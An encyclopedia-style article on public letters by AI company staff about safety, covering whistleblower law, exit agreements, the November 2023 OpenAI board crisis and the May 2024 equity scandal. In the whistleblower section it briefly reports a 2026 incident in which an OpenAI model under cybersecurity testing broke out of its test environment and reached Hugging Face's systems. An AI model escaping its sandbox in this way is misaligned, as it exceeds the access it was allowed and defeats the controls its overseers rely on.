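# Open letters by AI company employees demanding safety protections

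## What staff at AI companies may say, and what a joint letter adds

Open letters by AI company employees are public statements in which staff, often with former staff, ask their employers or governments to handle the risks of AI differently. Most come from frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. The letters began in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to resign en masse over the dismissal of their chief executive, Sam Altman. Later signatories asked for a right to warn the public, state regulation and, in July 2026, the means to slow AI development. How much a signatory risks depends on contracts, how these companies pay people, and US employment law.

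### What insiders know and what keeps them quiet

People inside an AI company discover much of what matters about a model's dangers before its release. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that their employers had non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well the protective measures work, and how likely different kinds of harm are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Regulators could in principle get it in other ways, such as through outside audits or incident reports. But Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory,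 and that often only the people who built a model have the expertise to see what is wrong with it.

Two kinds of contract restrict what current and former staff may say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to disclose the company's non-public information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public information. Suppose a former employee posts, "The company rushed out its last model, and the safety report on its website is an embarrassment." The release date and the report are both public, so the post doesn't breach a confidentiality agreement, but it does breach a non-disparagement agreement. If the post also included a score from an unpublished internal test, it would breach both.

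Almost every technology company has a good reason to use confidentiality agreements, since it has real secrets to keep. Non-disparagement agreements are harder to justify as a way to protect secrets, and OpenAI's use of them in exit paperwork caused a scandal in May 2024. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce either kind of agreement against somebody warning of a danger, and much of the deterrent effect comes from that uncertainty. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that an agreement can deter a potential whistleblower even where a court might well refuse to enforce it.

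Staff also have money at stake, because AI companies pay them partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Vested equity is the part an employee has already earned and would normally keep after leaving. Before OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, its staff held equity as profit participation units, a claim on future profits. Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so staff can often sell only in a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy equity from them. If the company controls when the sale happens and who may take part, a former employee who has fallen out with it may be unable to sell equity that is worth a lot of money on paper.

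Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have made fortunes from their equity. In February 2024 the venture firm Thrive Capital bought shares from OpenAI's staff at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported that staff at the two companies had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026. Anthropic's employees have had another way to sell since the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, when OpenAI was still private. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put their combined holding at $232 billion among roughly 5,300 people, an average of about $44 million each. They may not be able to sell all of it at once. Some months before the listing, Anthropic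 had been considering unusually long lockups, periods after a listing in which existing holders may not sell, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. Courts in many states make an exception when a dismissal violates a clearly established public policy, and dismissal for whistleblowing can qualify. LawAI warned that employees often cannot tell beforehand whether the exception applies, even with a lawyer's help. Proving retaliation is a separate problem. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and said the two were unrelated. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right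 On Its First Try*, used the case to argue that almost nobody outside the company could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, even if it was, and that colleagues draw their own conclusions.

### The gap in whistleblower law

Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern, for example by dismissal, demotion or loss of equity. Whistleblower protection laws prohibit retaliation against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger through certain channels. No US federal statute provides this protection to private-sector employees in general. Congress has legislated industry by industry, giving railway workers and food packers, for example, the right to bring federal claims under laws written for their industries. It has passed no such law specifically for AI researchers.

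For most AI staff, the most relevant statute is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It bars employers from retaliating against anyone who reports a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI rated it "quite strong", but it covers only reports of violations, and many of the things AI staff fear are not illegal because legislators have not yet addressed them.

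Bullock and Arnold consider a hypothetical case in which a company's own evaluation reveals that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. An employee reports the results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires the employee. After a disaster, an inventive prosecutor might win a conviction on some charge, but nobody could be sure in advance that the company had broken a law, so the employee could not be sure of being protected. The case became less hypothetical in 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and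 colleagues asked what would have happened to an employee who had foreseen this and told the government, and found the answer unclear.

A broader legal standard protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when nothing illegal has happened. It has covered federal government employees for decades, and an Illinois statute extends it to all kinds of employees in that state. California has since adopted a narrow version for AI, and members of Congress have introduced wider bills.

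There is a serious argument against protecting every disclosure. If the law shielded any employee who revealed anything about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one person who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Federal trade secret law gives employees a narrow immunity. They may disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover warnings to the public or warnings about something lawful.

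### The right to act together

Separately from whistleblower law, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who are not supervisors when they act together to improve their working lives, whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, gives examples in *Concerted activity*: colleagues may circulate a petition for better hours, or go jointly to their employer, a government agency or the media about problems at work. An open letter seems to fit these examples in form, but its subject poses a difficulty even for non-supervisory staff.

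In *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), employees of a paper manufacturer wanted to hand out a newsletter about the minimum wage and "right-to-work" laws. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Act can protect activity on such political subjects because they bore on the employees' interests as employees. The Court also assumed that the Act does not protect activity whose link to those interests is too remote, a limit that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, stressed in 1981. In *Organizing for Morality in High Tech*, Silbermann concluded that technology workers' campaigns about how their employer's business affects the wider public are almost certainly too remote to be protected.

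*Sustainability Meets Solidarity* (Gaskins, 2026) argues that the Act can cover employees who campaign on climate change if they present it as a workplace issue. The same reasoning may also help AI employees, though it would favour some demands over others. A letter asking an employer to drop its non-disparagement agreements concerns the signatories' own terms of employment. Signatories would find it much harder to tie their jobs to a demand that the whole industry slow down, because that demand concerns everybody.

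Even when their letter is on the right subject, employees can lose protection if they publicly disparage their employer's products without connecting the complaint to a labour dispute. Saying "our model is dangerous" comes close to that. The Eighth Circuit, another appeals court, ruled against employees of the company MikLin because it considered their poster campaign "so disloyal" that it exceeded their rights.

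The closest thing to a test case at a technology company ended without a ruling on whether the employees had been entitled to write their open letter. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers after they circulated a letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk, and in 2024 the labour board issued a complaint alleging that the dismissals were unlawful. The board dropped the case in February 2026 because, as Labor Relations Update's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026) explained, SpaceX fell under a different agency, the one that covers airlines and railways.

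### What a joint letter consists of

Every joint letter contains a demand, usually addressed to someone who could grant it, such as a board, a chief executive, a governor, or the companies as a group. Organisers face a trade-off over naming signatories. Named signatures can be checked and are more persuasive, but they also expose signatories to punishment by their employer. Of the thirteen signatories of the right-to-warn letter, six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three eminent outside scientists endorsed the letter by name.

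Readers can't check anonymous signatures, so organisers may verify each signatory, for instance through a work email address, and publish only the total. The total means little without the size of the workforce, since a thousand signatures would be a crisis at a company with a few thousand researchers and engineers. In late 2025, more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Andy Jassy, about the company's spending on AI and its effects on jobs and the climate. Amazon then employed about 1.53 million people (Fortune, 2025), so perhaps one in 1,500 had signed.

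In some letters, the signatories also threaten to resign or stop work. Most letters make no explicit threat, though one may be implied by who has signed. Technology workers had found before 2023 that collective pressure could succeed without a legal right behind it. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to supply the US Department of Defense with AI for analysing drone footage, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract. But acting collectively gave workers only uneven protection. Silbermann recorded that in November 2019 Google dismissed four engineers who had spoken out against its business decisions, alleging that they had violated data security policies.

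Employee pressure has force in AI because skilled developers are hard to replace and find other work easily. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* ranks them with suppliers of computing power as people who could destroy a company by withdrawing. It also concludes that employees with a lot of equity share the shareholders' appetite for profit and risk, so they may well use their leverage against a company's safety mission. The right-to-warn signatories are evidence that these incentives do not determine how every employee acts.

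A joint letter lets employees make their case publicly without disclosing non-public information. Leakers do disclose it, usually in secret and in breach of a confidentiality agreement. Someone who resigns and posts an explanation speaks alone and has already given up whatever influence the job provided. A formal complaint goes to an agency with legal powers, often in confidence, and must normally allege that somebody broke the law. In 2024, for example, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, arguing that the company's agreements violated the commission's rules. A public letter doesn't oblige any official to act, but it has the advantage of showing both the signatories and their employer how many colleagues agree.

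Some statements that AI staff sign put no pressure on their employers. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) among the signatories. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The sentence is addressed to no one and calls for no specific action by any company, so an employee could sign it alongside the chief executive at little risk. An open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and TIME observed that the most powerful people at the AI companies had not signed it. The extinction statement still helped later letter-writers, because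 executives who had signed it could not easily dismiss the danger as fantasy.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

The first staff letter is hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's unusual structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a "capped-profit" company beneath it, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole organization. The directors had a duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity, and no duty to make money for investors. OpenAI (2019) stated that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any time, and that only those without one could vote where the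 interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it supplied the computing power on which OpenAI ran. Fortune (2023) called the option of withholding that power Microsoft's "even bigger trump card".

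## November 2023: OpenAI staff threaten to resign unless the board does

OpenAI's board had six members in autumn 2023. Three ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had once been larger, and Willison (2023), summarising a New York Times report, wrote that the directors had been fighting for over a year, partly over who should replace departed members. With only six seats filled, four votes made a majority, and on Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman.

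### The five days

The directors publicly gave only one reason for removing Altman, which was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their work. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023) reproduces the statement. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep his job at the company, and he resigned the same day. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, whom the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis counted among the key leaders on GPT-4, also quit. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

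On Saturday morning Altman's circle met at his house and designed a backup company called "Phoenix", Brockman later told Farnam Street. The directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and making Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI. Toner testified in 2026 that she had thought this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever opposed the merger, and recalled that the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Saturday night most of OpenAI's employees, including Murati, publicly declared support for Altman and Brockman.

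Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night the directors replaced Murati, who had been trying to arrange Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. OpenAI's staff circulated their letter on Monday, and on the night of Tuesday 21 November Altman confirmed that he was returning as chief executive.

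### What the staff wrote

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the letter in full. The signatories mainly accused the directors of incompetence, writing that the way they had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had jeopardised the staff's work and "undermined our mission and company". They said the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations despite many requests, had negotiated in bad faith with OpenAI's executives, and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. They also said the directors had told the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

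The signatories wanted every current director to resign, and they wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a technology executive, and Hurd was a former congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year.

The threat was less definite than many headlines suggested. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's new group at Microsoft, which had assured them that it had positions for everyone. They were firmer in the next sentence, writing that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. But they named no date, and signing the letter did not count as giving notice, so they could all still stay whatever the board did.

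The letter mentions safety once, as something the staff were proud of: "Our work on AI safety and governance shapes global norms." They didn't ask for any test, limit or outside check on OpenAI's models. They also took no position on whether Altman had been candid with the board, and complained only that the directors had given no evidence.

The number of signatures rose through Monday. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* quoted an early post by the journalist Kara Swisher that gave the number as 505, and reported more than 700 by the afternoon. Data Center Dynamics recorded 721 at one point. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report that drew on people with direct knowledge. The Associated Press obtained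 a copy of the letter but could not confirm that all the signatures came from employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*. A spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter.

Sutskever had voted for the dismissal on Friday, but on Monday he signed the letter demanding that all the directors, himself included, resign. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted that morning. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change his position, according to the Financial Times. His reversal left only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner defending the decision.

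### Why the threat was credible

Threats of mass resignation are usually weak because everyone who leaves has to find another job, most give up equity, and nobody wants to be one of the few who actually go. Microsoft's offer mostly solved the problem of finding another job, because staff could move together to one employer and keep their managers. Other companies were also recruiting. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, described Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as one of the leaders of the hunt. Benioff offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay, and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI start-up Inflection invited them to "come run with us".

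Microsoft had agreed to match OpenAI's pay, but only verbally, according to a Business Insider investigation published after Altman's return and summarised in Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. One employee doubted that Microsoft would also pay people for the OpenAI equity they would lose.

Staff were about to have a chance to sell that equity. Fortune (2023) reported that Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. Equity normally gives people a reason to stay at a company, but Altman's dismissal weakened that reason. If he stayed away, the sale would probably collapse, and the equity of those who remained might be worth very little, so they had less to lose by threatening to follow him. Each new signature also made staying look worse, since a company without its researchers would be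 worth almost nothing. And as long as the sale could still be saved, staff had a strong reason to want the board to give in quickly. The sale went through in February 2024.

OpenAI's investors wanted the same outcome but had no vote, because a nonprofit board controlled the company. Thrive led an effort to bring Altman back, other venture firms explored legal action against the directors, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he would back Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. The employees had leverage that the investors lacked, because the directors could not run the laboratory without researchers.

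The directors gave staff almost no reason to take their side. They cited a lack of candour but gave no example of dishonesty. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* traced how the official explanations multiplied over the weekend. On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the cause of the firing was "a breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security. On Sunday night, Shear denied that it was a specific disagreement about safety but did not say what it was. Platformer judged that these statements together all but exonerated Altman, and that the directors' silence made him the hero of the story.

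The only remark from the directors that everybody heard was about destroying the company. Sutskever described the exchange under oath in October 2025. The executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and she put it even more directly than that. Her answer was a defensible reading of OpenAI's rules, which gave the directors a duty to humanity but no duty to keep the company alive. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer in November 2023 was definitely no. The remark must have sounded indifferent to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

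It also overlooked that the staff were threatening to carry on the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them. Directors who put the mission above the company might have accepted OpenAI's end if the work had ended with it. Sarah Kreps, the director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the dismissal might simply shift the fast pace of commercialisation out of OpenAI. If so, by holding firm the directors would have lost their control over the technology without slowing it down. According to the Financial Times, they were still prepared on Monday to test whether employees would really quit, but they settled a day later.

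### Was the dismissal about safety?

Many people saw Altman's dismissal as a clash between caution and commercial interests. Sutskever encouraged this view at a staff meeting the day after the dismissal, when he suggested that the board had removed Altman so that OpenAI's artificial general intelligence would benefit everyone. Platformer reported that some employees took him to mean that OpenAI was developing the technology too fast.

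Lightcap's and Shear's denials carry limited weight because Lightcap was an executive, not a director, and Shear had only just arrived when he posted his. But a week after Altman's return, a person familiar with the negotiations also told Semafor that neither risks from OpenAI's technology nor worries about the pace of its advances had prompted the directors to act. The person also dismissed press reports that researchers had written to the board about a breakthrough called Q*, saying the directors never received such a letter.

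The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired in December 2023, conducted the fullest inquiry. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors removed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because they were worried about unsafe or insecure products, how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but too fast, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

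WilmerHale's list of things that did not cause the dismissal covers what OpenAI told investors, customers and partners, but not what Altman told the directors, which was their whole complaint. WilmerHale also concluded that the statement of 17 November had accurately given the board's reasons, so it accepted that the directors had acted because of concerns about Altman's candour. The summary leaves open whether he had misled them, and outsiders can't settle this from the full report because OpenAI did not publish it (OODAloop, 2024). WilmerHale's client, the new board, also had an interest in the result, since it used the findings to endorse the decision to rehire Altman.

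Toner said in May 2024 that the crisis came to a head after she co-wrote an October 2023 paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, while they were already seriously discussing firing him. OpenAI's new directors answered former members' claims about safety in The Economist. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they cited WilmerHale to dispute that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary. Toner took part in the decision, so she is a good witness to what the directors believed. But she is also defending it, and her word alone can't establish what Altman said to the others.

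Sutskever's October 2025 deposition is better evidence in some ways. He gave it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another, and that he had thought the board should fire Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He was also testifying against his own financial interest, as he later revealed a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

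The same deposition shows that the memo's evidence was thin. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the others involved. One accusation, which bore directly on safety, was that Altman had lied to Murati about what a senior colleague thought about OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model at issue, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He thought the directors had rushed the whole process because they were inexperienced.

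When the case came to trial in spring 2026, Murati's recorded testimony supplied some of what the memo had left out. She said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner described "a pattern of behavior" in which no single event was decisive (Fortune, 2026). She also said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She said doubts were growing about whether the board was really overseeing the business just when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial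 general intelligence, Reuters reported.

The witnesses testified under oath and agreed on the main point, but they were speaking two and a half years after the events, in a case brought by a competitor of OpenAI whose lawyers wanted to show that Altman had betrayed the mission. Their testimony established that several people close to Altman did not trust him, but not that he had put an unsafe product on the market. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. An expert on nonprofits testified that no board could accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the allegations were true.

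People with direct knowledge of the dismissal have described a board that could not rely on its chief executive's word. One of Semafor's sources said that this had made it impossible for the directors to uphold the mission. Nobody with direct knowledge has described a particular model that the directors wanted to stop or a schedule they wanted to slow. But a board whose job is to make sure that powerful AI benefits humanity has to know what the company is building and which reviews it has passed, so dishonesty would have weakened its control over safety even if every product so far had been harmless. It is reasonable to say that the directors were trying to protect their ability to oversee the company, including on safety, but the evidence does not show that they voted to dismiss him in order to slow down AI.

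### What a signature meant

An employee could have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, fear for the company, financial interest or pressure from colleagues. The signatures don't show which of these motives applied, so even a large number of them doesn't establish what staff thought of Altman.

Some of the loyalty was real. Voss (2023), an engineer who had joined in 2019 to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again". Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reported that several signatories held work visas that they could lose if they had to quit. But Semafor found that some employees began looking for work at competing AI companies even after it was clear that Altman would return, which suggests that his absence was not their only worry.

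Others signed to save the company, whatever they thought of Altman. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, though he still believed what he had written in his memo. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Once Microsoft had made its offer and hundreds of colleagues seemed ready to leave, even an employee who sympathised with the board and wanted a nonprofit to control the technology had a good reason to ask for Altman back.

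The argument that money motivated staff rests on what some of them told Business Insider afterwards. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth about $2 million over four years, and some people received far more. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes one employee who conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO" but pointed to the "millions and millions of dollars" at stake. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current one said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. Another thought that staff would have moved to Microsoft, but would then have left for smaller AI companies at the first opportunity. These few anonymous accounts, from a staff of 770, can't show how many colleagues felt the same.

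Several employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. Longtime staff with high standing in the company and a lot of equity had drafted the letter, and the signers' names were public. Signing a staff letter usually exposes an employee to punishment, but here the risk lay in not signing, because executives had signed and the man the letter supported would be running the company again if it succeeded. By Monday night only 23 employees had not signed. Some may have been ill, on leave or out of reach, but a colleague looking at the list could not have told them from dissenters. The first 505 signatures are therefore probably better evidence of what staff believed than the last hundred.

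Weak evidence suggests that support was lower among some researchers who worked on safety-related questions. A paper on using AI to explain the inner workings of AI models had nine authors still at OpenAI, and only five of them had signed when the list had 702 names. The group is too small to support much of a conclusion, and another 45 people signed later that day.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, said in a podcast interview that he had declined to sign, according to Zvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, reportedly for leaking. It alleged that a document he had shared contained sensitive information, which he denied. Aschenbrenner also said that he had faced questions about his team's "loyalty to the company", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. This is largely his own account, and it doesn't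 prove that his refusal to sign counted against him. Still, if staff did face questions about loyalty after the revolt, the pressure some had felt to sign was real.

### The anonymous letter of 21 November

While the two sides were negotiating on Tuesday, a second letter appeared online, from people who called themselves "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees". They accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation" and urged the directors to stand firm. They asked the board to extend Shear's promised investigation back to August 2018, when, by their account, OpenAI began turning from a nonprofit into a business. They also asked it to invite private statements from former employees and protect their identities.

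The authors claimed that about half of OpenAI's staff had left between January 2018 and July 2020, and that the company had pushed many of them out to ease the change. They also complained that Lightcap had promised to publish the documents setting out OpenAI's profit caps but never did. They wrote that staff followed Altman in the revolt out of "fear of retribution" and the hope of gains from their profit participation units.

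Gizmodo reprinted the letter but found no evidence that it was genuine and warned that it might well be a hoax, though it noted that the details were oddly specific. The letter spread mostly because Musk shared a link to it. The writers gave neither their names nor their number, and no organiser vouched for them. Later testimony about Altman's honesty doesn't authenticate the letter, because the board had already accused him of a lack of candour, and a hoaxer could have built on that accusation. If the writers were who they said they were, they had reason to hide their names, because the exit agreements then in force, which became public the following May, barred former staff who had signed them from criticising the company.

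Whoever wrote it, the letter did not change the outcome. That night the directors agreed to take Altman back.

### The new board and the limits of staff power

The staff got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The letter had proposed Taylor and Hurd as directors, and Taylor became chair, but Hurd was not appointed. The former Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, although the staff had demanded that every director resign. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, which they had at first tried to keep, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. The directors had won these concessions in the negotiations, and the signatories had not asked for any check on Altman.

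Altman was off the board for less than four months. When OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review in March 2024, it restored his seat and added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gave employees a new way to report concerns inside the company but no protection if they warned the public.

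Staff had learned that they could overturn a decision the company's rules reserved for the board. OpenAI's investors, with billions of dollars at stake, could not do this alone. But the circumstances were unusually favourable to the staff. They were supporting their chief executive, the largest investor had offered to hire them all, and a share sale gave them a common deadline. Safety researchers who later wanted to restrain the company could not count on any of these advantages. Even in November, OpenAI did not fully trust its staff. According to Semafor, it locked the research team's laptops during the five days for fear that somebody would copy its code.

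Staff did not get an explanation when they won Altman's return. A week later, a senior employee told Semafor that they were glad to have him back but "still in the dark about a lot of things". Campbell worried about the directors whom the revolt had brought in, and told the jury in 2026 that they did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

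## May 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements are exposed and withdrawn

When employees left OpenAI, the company asked them to promise never to criticise it and told them they might lose their vested equity if they refused. This gave former employees a strong reason to stay out of the fight over Sam Altman in November 2023. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in two reports for Vox in May 2024, and within a week OpenAI had given up most of it.

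### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units. An easily overlooked condition in the terms required anyone who left to sign a "general release" or forfeit their units, including those already vested. In legal use, this phrase normally means a waiver of claims, in which a departing employee promises not to sue over anything that has happened so far. A recruit who read the contract closely could have accepted the condition without expecting any limit on what they might say later.

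Employees learned the remaining terms when they left. OpenAI sent them a separation letter stating that anybody with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Besides waiving claims, the release imposed confidentiality, sent disputes to private arbitration, and prohibited the signatory from recruiting OpenAI's staff or interfering with its business. It also contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that this forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that they could lose all their vested equity by refusing to sign the agreement or by breaking it. Somebody who signed in 2020 and criticised the company in 2024 would therefore have risked every unit they had not yet sold.

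The release also forbade former employees to reveal that it existed, so they could not warn their colleagues. Current staff normally did not see the document until they resigned. When a former employee didn't criticize the company, outsiders couldn't tell whether that person had no criticism or had promised not to voice it.

The incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave OpenAI further powers. It could reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". It also had complete discretion over who could sell units in a tender offer, and a former employee it excluded might be unable to sell for many years.

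Some of those who left came under pressure to sign quickly. The terms allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative refused. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". After a third declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned instead that, without a signature, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

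A court might well have refused to enforce the promise of silence. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering only to let people keep what they had already earned. Staff who had agreed in advance to sign a general release had also not clearly agreed to a lifelong ban on criticism. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". IT Brew (2024) pointed out that the National Labor Relations Board had severely restricted non-disparagement terms in severance agreements the year before, though not for supervisors. But an employee with a week to decide had to weigh the chance of winning a lawsuit against the possible loss of most of their savings.

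### What Daniel Kokotajlo put at stake

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in spring 2024. He posted that he did so after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to keep his units by signing the release and saying nothing more about his reasons, and confirmed publicly that he had to surrender his equity to leave without signing. Piper described it as probably "a huge sum of money" but gave no figure. A 2026 account put it at nearly $2 million.

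He had been ready to give up a fortune to keep the right to state his opinion of OpenAI. His refusal did not release him from the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined the company. He could tell people that he no longer trusted its leaders, but he could not support this with unpublished test results or internal plans.

Kokotajlo was probably not the first person to refuse to sign, though some accounts describe him that way. The employee who hired a lawyer had also declined the first version that OpenAI sent him. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online list meant to establish which former staff could speak freely, removed several people after they reported that they had never signed. At least one former employee had left before any equity vested, so OpenAI could not threaten to take it away. Kokotajlo was unusual in refusing when he had a great deal to lose and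 in saying publicly that he had refused.

He kept the units in the end. On 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

### From the first report to the release

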